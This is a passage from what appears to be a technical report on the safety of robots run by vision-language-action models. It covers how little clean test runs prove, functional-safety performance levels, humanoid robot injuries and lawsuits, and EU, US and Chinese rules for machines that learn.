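| Adding AEGIS to OpenVLA-OFT, for placing a mug and a pudding | Avoidance, 86% to 100% | Task success, 38% to 0% |
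| Adding AEGIS to OpenVLA-OFT, for moving a bowl off a cabinet | Avoidance, 24% to 66% | Steps in contact per run, 21.7 to 47.7 |

In the bowl task, the filter cut the number of runs with a collision from 38 to 17 out of 50. Among runs with a collision, though, the average time in contact rose from 28 steps to about 140, perhaps because the arm got stuck against the obstacle. The avoidance rate doesn't measure how long contact lasts. The number of collisions matters most when the obstacle is a glass, but duration also matters when the robot traps someone's hand.

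Li and colleagues also list a collision rate, which is the number of collisions divided by the number of time steps. A robot that takes twice as long but has the same number of collisions gets half the rate, so this measure favors slower robots.

### What a clean record can show

Huang and colleagues' filtered policies had no collisions in 20 runs per condition. If the true chance of a collision is p per run, the chance of 20 runs without a collision is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 5 percent at p = 13.9 percent. The test therefore rules out only collision rates above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

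For n clean runs, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n. The last column applies the limit to a household robot that does 50 tasks a day.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Quick rule, 3/n | Collisions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 7 a day |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 2 or 3 a day |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 5 a week |
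| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 a week |

Testers would need about 55,000 runs without a collision to show that this robot collides at most once a year. Any collision during the test raises the upper limit on the true collision rate. Agarwal's filtered arm touched the hand-carried object in 3 of 16 runs, or 19 percent, and the true rate could be as high as 42 percent.

Small differences between methods need the same caution. On *SafeDojo*'s Long tasks at Level I, training on reward alone raised task success from 45 to 49 percent and lowered safe success from 34 to 31.5 percent. Chance could easily produce the drop in safe success, which is only 5 runs in 200, so these results are weak evidence that the robot became less safe as it became more capable.

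The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. SafeLIBERO's 1,600 runs cover only 16 tasks, and with AEGIS on OpenVLA-OFT, avoidance at Level I ranged from 40 percent on one task to 100 percent on others. For predicting how the robot would do on a new task, the sample size is therefore closer to 16 than to 1,600, and more runs of the same tasks would only make their average more precise.

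### Why a performance level is a different number

Engineers rate the safety functions of machines in another way. A safety function is an action such as cutting motor power when a scanner detects a person. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, assigns each function a performance level from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it can stop the function from working, as when a switch welds shut and the motors stay powered.

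If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5 percent at T = 3/λ, which gives the testing times in the table.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit | Time for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
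| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |

To demonstrate level d, a thousand identical units would have to run for about four months without a dangerous failure. Twenty one-minute runs without a collision cannot rule out a rate of 8 collisions per hour. That is 8 million times the upper limit for level d, but the ratio doesn't measure how far the robot is from being safe enough, because the limit applies to failures of a protective function, which cause harm only when someone needs that function.

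This difference makes a separate safety function so useful. Suppose a policy would make the robot strike someone once an hour if nothing stopped it, and a safety function that covers this hazard fails dangerously once in a million hours. If people repair the function after the first accident, its failures cause at most about one accident per million hours. That limit would be the same if the policy would otherwise cause ten strikes an hour.

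Engineers can show such low rates by calculation because the function is simple. Suppose one channel, a sensor wired to a switch that cuts the power, has a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years. Its failure rate is 1/876,000, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is slightly too high for level d. If engineers add a second such channel and a self-test that finds any fault within 24 hours, the function fails only when both channels fail within a day of each other. That happens at a rate of about 2 × (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24, or 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

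That figure is too optimistic, because one cause, such as overheating, can disable both channels. If 2 percent of failures disable both channels, the rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, still far below the limit for level d. The standard therefore also covers the architecture, the share of faults the self-tests detect, protection against shared causes and how the software was developed. Manufacturers can measure the parts' failure rates by switching many of them millions of times.

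No comparable calculation exists for a VLA. Its billions of parameters are not separate parts with known failure rates, and it can output a dangerous motion while all its hardware works perfectly. A filter that depends on learned perception has the same problem. When AEGIS picks the wrong obstacle, no component has broken, so running it on a certified computer would not make the choice more reliable. Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 1.5's ability to detect people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

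A performance level is also limited, because it describes how reliably a function does its specified job but not whether that job is enough. A scanner that monitors the floor can meet level d and still miss a hand that reaches over its beam.

### When the policy changes

In principle, testers could apply a collision result to an updated policy if they knew how little its behavior had changed. Suppose the old and new versions choose the same action chunk at least 99 percent of the time in every situation. Over a run of 30 chunks, the chance that they diverge at some point could be as high as 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰), so the collision rate could rise by as much as 26 percentage points. It would probably rise far less, but testers can't confirm that from the old test.

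If all 414 of Recap's autonomous espresso attempts had come from one version of the model and nobody had been hit, the upper limit on the chance of hitting someone would be 0.7 percent per attempt. RL Token updates its small networks continually during training, so no version completes even one attempt.

Testing many versions of a policy also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. A policy that collides in 14 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing a 20-run test without a collision. If developers test 20 such versions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. They need to test the version they choose on fresh runs, because the results used to select it overstate its safety.

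A change outside the policy can matter as much as a change to it. In a 40-scene comparison, *Tripwire* replaced the supervising agent's language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with Claude Opus 5.5. Task success fell only slightly, from 15 scenes to 13, but the number of scenes in which the robot touched the person rose from 9 to 17. Testers who checked only task success would have missed the increase in contact. Running both versions on the same scenes made the difference easier to detect, and developers could do the same after every update.

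A separate safety function mostly keeps its rating after a policy update, but the new policy can make the function's parts wear out faster. For a switch, the mean time to dangerous failure is B/(0.1·n), where B is the number of operations by which 10 percent of such switches have failed dangerously and n is the number of operations per year. If B is 1.3 million and the robot stops 15 times an hour around the clock, the mean time is about 100 years. A new policy that triggers twice as many stops reduces it to about 50 years.

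## Which incidents have been reported, and what caused them?

Accident reports cover conditions that tests usually leave out, such as crowds, untrained operators and children who walk up to the robot. Humanoid robots have hurt several people since 2025, mostly during shows. No report of these injuries names a VLA as the controller. Where the control method is known, the robot was usually performing a prepared routine or copying a person's movements.

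| Date | Robot and place | What happened | Reported harm | Control method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Unitree H1, festival in Tianjin | Lurched at a visitor who held out a hand | None | Unknown |
| May 2025 | Unitree H1, test in China | Moved wildly near an engineer and knocked over a computer | No injury described | Automatic balancing, reportedly |
| July 2025 | Unitree H1, laboratory | Thrashed while hanging from a crane, which collapsed | Damaged equipment | Unknown |
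| 12 November 2025 | Unitree humanoid, museum in Xiangyang | Kicked a five-year-old girl in the face | Four lost teeth, three stitches | Operator's command |
| December 2025 | Unitree G1, test in China | Kicked an engineer | Pain | Copying a person's movements |
| February 2026 | Humanoid, shopping centre in Chengdu | Left its path and knocked over an elderly spectator | Bruising | Preset path |
| March 2026 | Humanoid, shopping centre in Linyi | Struck a boy with its leg | Injury, no details | Martial-arts routine |
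| March 2026 | Unitree G1, festival in Shanxi | Hit a child with its arm | Injury, no details | Dance routine |
| June 2026 | Unitree G1, amusement park in Urumqi | Kicked a boy in the stomach | Pain, reportedly nothing serious | Martial-arts routine |
| 8 October 2026 | Probably an EngineAI T800, Medellín | Hit a man on the head, then kicked in a glass cabinet | A fall, no serious injury | Dance routine for the blow |

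### Kicks in front of a crowd

The girl in Xiangyang was visiting the museum with her kindergarten. The kick knocked out one front tooth and loosened another, which also fell out, and she lost two more milk teeth during treatment. These details come from *5岁女童遭机器人踢中面部4颗牙齿脱落，家属索赔15万遭拒* (2026), a newspaper report that the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) reposted. The accident happened nine months before it became national news in August 2026, which is sometimes given as the date of the accident itself.

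The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) adds that the operator was still in training and that the show had no barrier, warning line or attendant. The company running the show, which confirmed that Unitree had made the robot, offered the family 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs, while the family wanted 150,000 in total. 胡's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (Yicai, 2026) reports that a museum employee later confirmed a settlement but kept its terms private.

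In Urumqi, a humanoid robot doing a spinning kick hit a boy who had leaned in close. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". That may well be true, since a robot can carry out a programmed kick perfectly and still hit someone standing nearby. More reliable parts would not have protected the boy. The robot needed to detect him and stop, or the organisers needed a fence to keep him out of reach.

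*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 N, the weight of 10 kilograms. This seems too low for a peak force. In the spring model behind the ISO speed limits, a leg with an effective mass of 5 kg needs to move at only 0.3 metres per second to hit an adult's chest with 100 N. At 3 metres per second, it would hit with 1,000 N, more than three times the ISO limit for such an impact. Nobody has published a measured force for any of these kicks.

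Organisers in Linyi had taken more care, putting up a safety line and repeatedly telling people to stay back, but a boy crossed the line to touch the robots. The rental company said a robot can't stop a routine in time once it has received the command. An action chunk that runs to its end regardless of what the cameras record poses the same problem, but a martial-arts routine can last much longer.

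The delay also determines how much space a show needs. *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (观察者网, 2026) reports that Unitree's launch video for its H2-X humanoid tells users to stay at least 2 to 3 metres away. If the robot's leg reaches 1 metre, someone who walks towards it from that distance at 1.6 metres per second comes within reach in 0.6 to 1.3 seconds. The advice therefore works only if people stay where they are or the robot can stop within about a second. On 22 October 2026, the day after its release, an H2-X fell during a flip at a conference in Hangzhou and one of its lower legs came off. The report mentions no injuries.

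The Medellín robot hit Westcol, a Colombian streamer, on the back of the head during a live broadcast. 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, describes the blow as part of a prepared dance and suggests that an operator's mistake may have caused the later kick at the cabinet. It calls the robot a Unitree G1 but gives its height as about 1.7 metres, and a G1 is 1.3 metres tall. 网易's *宇树机器人又伤人？* (2026), a self-published article, identifies the robot from the video as a T800 by EngineAI, which is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms. Westcol also called it a T800, so the robot was very likely that model.

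The same self-published article identifies the Chengdu robot as a G1, but 中国新闻周刊 gives its height as about 1.6 metres, so its model is uncertain too. Both sources report that the robot left its planned path and bruised an elderly person. There was no physical barrier in Chengdu or Urumqi.

A prepared routine, in which people choose the motion, can still involve machine learning. A performing humanoid may use a neural network to follow a recorded movement without falling over, but unlike a VLA, this network doesn't choose the movement. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, warns that crowds easily block a robot's sensors, so organisers shouldn't rely on the robot to notice a running child. Zhou adds that many shows run robots at full torque and range of movement for the sake of the performance.

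### Robots under test

A Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements during a test. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, collects press reports from late December 2025. The reports agree that the kick hurt the engineer, but they differ on whether the cause was a delay in the copying or an error in judging distance. A delay could easily be enough. If the robot repeats a person's kick half a second late, and the person is walking toward it, they will be 80 centimetres closer by then.

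The evidence for the three H1 cases is weaker because it consists mainly of AI-written summaries for the OECD monitor. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* attributes the Tianjin case to a programming or sensor error. It lists physical injury as a type of harm but notes that nobody reported an injury. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* describes the May case as an attack on an engineer but names no injury. It attributes the movements, which ended only when somebody cut all power, to a fault in automatic balancing.

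OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* describes a robot that thrashed in July and narrowly missed nearby technicians. The entry gives no technical cause. The robot may have been trying to balance while it hung in the air. When the feet have nothing under them, the balance controller's corrections don't work, and the controller may respond with larger ones. If that is what happened, checking that the feet were on the ground before balancing started would have prevented the thrashing. Confirming this cause would require the robot's sensor readings and motor commands.

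### The Figure AI lawsuit

The case closest to VLAs involves Figure, whose humanoids run its Helix models, but it concerns a dismissal rather than an injury. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had rejected several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

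Gruendel's most serious allegation, recounted in the blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, is that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull. That would be far above the 65 N that ISO allows on the face. His lawyers said a robot had already cut a quarter-inch (6-millimetre) gash into a steel refrigerator door, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio. Gruendel also accuses executives of pushing to weaken safety measures, according to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics.

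Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would refute his claims in court, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning*. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since.

Even if the claims are all true, they don't establish that a VLA caused the gash. The greatest force a robot can exert depends on its motors, its moving mass and the limits in its low-level controller. A robot able to fracture a skull could also do so under remote control or during a scripted movement. The force claim is therefore mainly about hardware and controller limits, which engineers can measure whatever model the robot runs. Published force measurements for Figure 02 would settle more of this dispute than any test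 of Helix.

### The Tesla lawsuit and injuries during maintenance

Another lawsuit, for $51 million, concerns an accident at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. The accident happened on 22 July 2023 and involved an industrial arm made by FANUC, according to the complaint that Rohrlich (2025), in *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million*, obtained for The Independent. Some accounts instead attribute the accident to Tesla's Optimus humanoid and date it to 2025, which is the year of the lawsuit.

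Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, was helping an engineer take the arm apart. As the engineer tried to remove the motor at the arm's base, the arm swung free, threw Hinterdobler to the floor and knocked him unconscious. He alleges that a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes) added to the force. He blames Tesla for not ensuring that the robot was unpowered, secured and stable, and FANUC for negligent design. He also says Tesla has refused to show him video of the accident.

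Manufacturing Dive gives different filing dates than Rohrlich does but confirms the robot and the date of the accident. It adds that Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that California's workers' compensation law bars such claims. No decision on that request appears to have been reported.

If Hinterdobler's account is right, no safeguard in the control software could have protected him. A learned policy, a safety filter and a torque limit all act through the motors, but the energy was stored in the counterbalance, and removing the motor can release such energy even with the power off.

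Conventional robots have a much longer record of injuries. Manufacturing Dive cites a 2024 study of US government data that found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022. They caused 93 injuries, including amputated fingers and broken bones. Several of the best-documented accidents happened to people servicing a machine. In 2015, a FANUC robot trapped and killed a maintenance engineer at a car parts factory in Michigan. On 5 February 2019, a worker went inside a machine to find a fault in a laser and closed the interlocked door, and the robot's arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The Machine Record describes this case in *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, based on a federal accident record.

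An interlock normally stops a machine from running while its door is open, so somebody who closes the door from inside may remove their own protection. A few cases are enough to show that a fence doesn't protect people whose job takes them behind it, but not what share of robot injuries happens this way.

People who attend a learning robot often go behind it to reset the task, at least about 540 times in HIL-SERL's timing-belt experiment. At a hypothetical rate of one injury per 10,000 resets, that experiment would carry a 5 percent risk of injury, and a laboratory that ran one like it every week could expect nearly three injuries a year.

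A research arm is far weaker than one in a car factory, so most injuries would probably be milder. But a learning robot also starts its next attempt as soon as its program detects that the scene is ready, and it may not begin with the same movement as last time. The motors should therefore stay disabled while anyone is within reach, and the restart button should be where a person leaning over the table cannot press it. For larger machines, attendants also need to secure anything that could fall or spring loose.

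A second person can also stop the robot. Rohrlich recounts a reported 2021 accident at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, in which a robot pinned an engineer against a wall until a colleague hit the emergency stop. A trapped person may not be able to reach a button, so someone who resets a robot alone needs a stop control they can wear or hold.

### What the reports leave unknown

None of these cases is a confirmed injury by a VLA-controlled robot. This is weak evidence that VLAs are safe, because nobody knows how many hours such robots have spent near people. 观察者网 cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 69 percent went to research, education, shows and government data collection. One can't tell from shipment figures which robots run a VLA, or for how long.

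Comparisons between brands have the same problem. Unitree appears most often in Chinese injury reports, but it also shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about a third of the market, and many of them perform in public. The article on 网易 warns that such counts are not accident rates. It also argues that shipments can't be the whole explanation, because Unitree's competitor AgiBot shipped about 8,400 robots in the first half of 2026 but is less prominent in these reports. The article suggests that Unitree's reputation for acrobatic shows may account for much of the difference.

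Many accidents probably never reach the news. A former robot rental worker told 胡 that colleagues' robots had bumped into children during shows. The Xiangyang case became widely known only after months of argument over compensation, so a quick settlement might have kept it private. Accidents in laboratories or homes, where no audience is filming, are even less likely to become public.

The OECD monitor can't fill this gap, because counting its entries as injuries by autonomous robots would give the wrong number. *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* files the Xiangyang kick under August 2026 and refers to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed an operator. *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* counts the Figure lawsuit as an incident, although it states that no harm had occurred. *Humanoid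 Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* combines the Chengdu injury with a case in Shenzhen where a robot only fell over on a stage.

The monitor's automatic classification is also inconsistent. It labelled most press reports of the G1's kick in December as incidents but labelled one as a hazard, which means that harm was possible but had not occurred. The monitor is still useful for finding press reports, but a researcher has to read them to learn what happened.

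Often no official body establishes the cause. Luo Sikai, a lawyer whom 胡 interviewed, points out that Chinese traffic police issue a finding of responsibility after a car crash, while someone hurt by a robot has to go to court. Insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on, and manufacturers may not want to share their data. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want accidents involving robots in public places to be reported. Whether the law requires this depends on the country and the setting.

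A report would also be of little use without the robot's control log. Suppose a robot arm running a VLA hits someone's hand. The model may have commanded the motion, the filter may have missed the hand, the low-level controller may have overshot, or the supervisor may have pressed the stop button too late. A video of the accident would look the same in all four cases. To identify the cause, investigators need a log that records the camera images, each action chunk, the filter's corrections, the motor torques and the stop signals on a common clock. They also need the exact version of the model that was running. With a method like RL Token, that version may no longer exist when the investigation starts unless the developers save copies during training.

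## What do standards and laws require?

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require some of the records that accident investigators need. It requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded to a machine to be kept for five years, and machines that learn must also store data on their safety-related decisions for a year. But these rules cover the software that protects people, which need not include the VLA that moves the arm. Most standards and laws likewise set detailed requirements for the safety functions around a learned policy and few for the policy itself.

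### How a standard gains force

Experts write standards by consensus, and a standard is not legally binding by itself. In the EU, the European Commission can make one a harmonised standard by citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities then presume that a product built to it meets the matching legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains this for AI systems, and the same principle applies to machines. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but then has to prove safety some other way.

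Manufacturers have to assess the risks even where no harmonised standard exists yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to work from current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology. A standard can therefore matter in court even if no law cites it. Buyers can also make a standard compulsory by writing it into a purchase contract, and insurers can do so by making it a condition of cover.

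### Which standard covers which robot

ISO divides robots mainly by where they work. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access. The table shows the stage of each draft as of June 2026.

| Standard | Covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft, awaiting approval |
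| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Committee draft |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| ISO 26264-1 | Datasets for training and testing humanoids | Committee draft |

The new ISO 13482, which will replace the 2014 edition, is the closest to publication and may already be out. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists it as registered for formal approval, and a webinar notice from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026".

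No current safety standard fully covers a humanoid that carries bins in a factory. According to the British manufacturing association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. Novanta, which is helping to write it, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 and should take three years. The standard will therefore likely be published around mid-2028, about a year after Agility plans to ship Digit 5. DIN, the German standards institute, also lists a European version in *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The European Commission could later cite that version.

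ISO 25785-1 would not apply to most of the humanoids that have hurt people. It excludes robots outside industrial environments and robots whose speed and direction of travel only an operator controls. If any standard applied to a humanoid that performs kicks in a shopping centre, it would be ISO 13482.

ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it would matter mainly for types of robots that have no standard of their own.

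### What the standards require of a learned policy

ISO 10218 limits a learned policy mostly through requirements on the robot's safety functions. Engineers have to show that contact stays within the force and pressure limits, or that the robot stops before it reaches anyone, and that the safety functions that ensure this are reliable enough. These requirements are the same whether the motion comes from a vision-language-action model (VLA) or an engineer's program. The standard doesn't cover training data or how well a policy performs in unfamiliar situations.

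This suits a VLA in one respect, because nobody has to predict what the network will do. But some harms have no separate safety function to prevent them, such as spilling hot coffee on someone or handing them a knife blade-first. The risk assessment must still address these hazards, and ISO 10218 gives manufacturers little help in showing that a learned policy avoids them.

ISO 26264-1 deals with the data a policy learns from. According to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a page from Albania's standards office, DPS, the standard covers a dataset's whole life, from planning to disposal, and sets requirements for quality, security and privacy. Good data is useful but doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, as the joint-limit experiment with π0.5 showed.

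ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sorts uses of AI by how closely they are connected to a safety function. At the closest level, the AI makes decisions within the function, such as whether a camera image contains a person. At level C, the AI is outside the function but can affect it indirectly. A VLA behind an automatic stop belongs at this level, since a new policy that moves toward people twice as often also triggers the stop twice as often. At level D, the AI is kept separate from the safety function and cannot affect it even indirectly.

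TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A large neural network that detects people would be Class II at best. The report offers only guidance, which its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn into requirements.

### Europe's rule for machines that learn

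The EU's Machinery Regulation (European Parliament and Council, 2023) replaces a 2006 directive, partly because newer machines "can learn to perform new actions". Software that performs a safety function now counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately. A developer who sold an AEGIS-type filter as protection for people would therefore be selling a safety component.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that always need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Two of these categories concern machine learning. The first is safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The second is machines with such a system built in, for which the notified body assesses only that system.

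Manufacturers of products on a second list can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, confirms that this option doesn't exist for products on the first list. A VLA that only chooses how to do a task doesn't put a robot on the first list, but a learned person detector that stops the robot probably does.

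The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as Intertek (2025) points out, so it is unclear which systems the term covers. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning in use. Intertek argues that it covers most trained networks, even if they stopped learning before sale, because their unpredictable behaviour comes from training.

The narrow reading seems closer to the text. A passage quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions requires manufacturers to consider hazards from "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" during a machine's life, and a frozen network doesn't evolve. But the broad reading fits the danger better, because a frozen detector can also miss a person. Intertek sells certification and would gain from the broad reading. The Commission is writing a guide that may settle the question. IBF Solutions reports that the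 expert group approved the first chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on the safety of control systems.

One requirement does apply to the policy. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A VLA is part of the control system, so if it keeps learning, the manufacturer has to define beforehand what the robot may do and where. A bounding box can easily define the space, but the task is much harder to define for a robot that takes any instruction in ordinary language.

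The regulation also lets companies display non-compliant machines at trade fairs and demonstrations, on the grounds that this "would not present any safety risk", though organisers must still protect people during demonstrations. The kicks described earlier happened at shows outside the EU, but they are a good reason to doubt that displays are harmless.

### How the AI Act now treats machines

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prevents these rules from applying directly to learned safety components in machines. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP.

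The Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Compulsory incident reports would help with the shortage of accident data, though only for high-risk systems.

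A VLA might not be a safety component. Under the amended definition, a safety component is either meant to prevent harm or is a part "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or property. AI that only automates a task doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. If a separate safety controller keeps people safe whatever the VLA does, the VLA's failure shouldn't endanger them. Without such a controller, the VLA could well be a safety component.

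However, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment, and a robot generally needs that only if it has a learned safety function. A robot with a learned person detector would therefore fall under the high-risk rules, while one with a VLA and no protection might not. The unprotected robot would still be illegal, because the Machinery Regulation requires every manufacturer to deal with hazards from moving parts. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, but the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note that these create no new obligations.

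European trade unions opposed the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They fear a weaker version of the AI Act's safeguards and argue that standards can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Industry groups wanted to avoid two overlapping assessments. The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that this would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year.

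The delay is a weaker objection than it first appears, because the same amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to 2 August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation's own rule on learned safety functions starts about 18 months before that. The unions' worry about content is more serious, because nobody yet knows what the Commission will write. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

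### Two arms with weekly updates

Suppose a factory has two robot arms, each controlled by a VLA. Engineers fine-tune the first arm's VLA every week but leave the arm's certified safety controller unchanged, including its laser scanner and its speed and force limits. On the second arm, a neural network detects people in camera images and stops the arm, and engineers retrain that network every week.

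The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must carry out the assessment. The manufacturer must also cover the software updates it foresees in its original risk assessment.

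| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the VLA for the same task, tool and load | No, if the manufacturer planned for it |
| Teaching the VLA to toss parts into a bin | Probably, since parts can fly beyond the protected area |
| Replacing the gripper with a knife | Yes, unless the original assessment covered blades |
| Retraining the network that stops the arm | Yes, and probably by a notified body |
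| Retraining a network that can only slow the arm further | Usually not |

The first arm's weekly updates need no new assessment if the original one assumed that the VLA might output any motion within the limits, because that assessment already covers anything an updated model can do. The task must also stay within the same boundaries, so the manufacturer should write down the permitted tools, loads, speeds and workspace. If a customer uploads 50 demonstrations of tossing parts, the customer may become responsible for the new assessment, even though another company supplied the model.

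For the second arm, planning the updates isn't enough, because a plan doesn't show that the network still detects people after each update. Retraining might improve detection of people in bright vests but worsen it for people in dark clothes. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, testers would need about 3,000 approaches without a miss. At 20 seconds per approach, that takes almost 17 hours for each version. Even a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would be high for a device that has to stop the arm many times a day.

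EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists several assessment routes that the law offers. In a type-examination, a notified body approves a design, and changes that may affect compliance need further approval. This would be very slow with weekly retraining. Under full quality assurance, the body instead assesses the manufacturer's process for designing and testing its products, which could include how it retrains and checks each detector. This route is probably more practical for frequent updates.

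The AI Act has a more explicit rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider set out in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But this rule is in Article 43, which the Commission doesn't have to carry over into the Machinery Regulation. The words "foreseen or planned" may have a similar effect, though they don't specify how detailed the plan must be.

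It would be simpler to give the second arm a certified scanner as well. If the scanner alone provides the required protection and the learned detector can only slow the arm further, the weekly retraining usually shouldn't need a new assessment.

### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent approval before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance. The general duty clause also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm.

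ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but inspectors can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. An employer who fine-tunes a vision-language-action (VLA) model every week therefore needs no permission, but remains responsible for the hazards of every version. OSHA protects workers, so it doesn't cover a family with a robot at home. Intertek's webinar notice describes UL 3300 as the North American requirement for service robots.

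In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards specifically for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft plan covers capability tests, safety governance, ethics and unique identifiers for robots. Identifiers would help after accidents, since press reports have disagreed about which model was involved. But this is still a plan for standards, and public comment closed only on 23 September. Xinhua doesn't mention any requirement to retest a policy after fine-tuning.

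### Are the rules too late?

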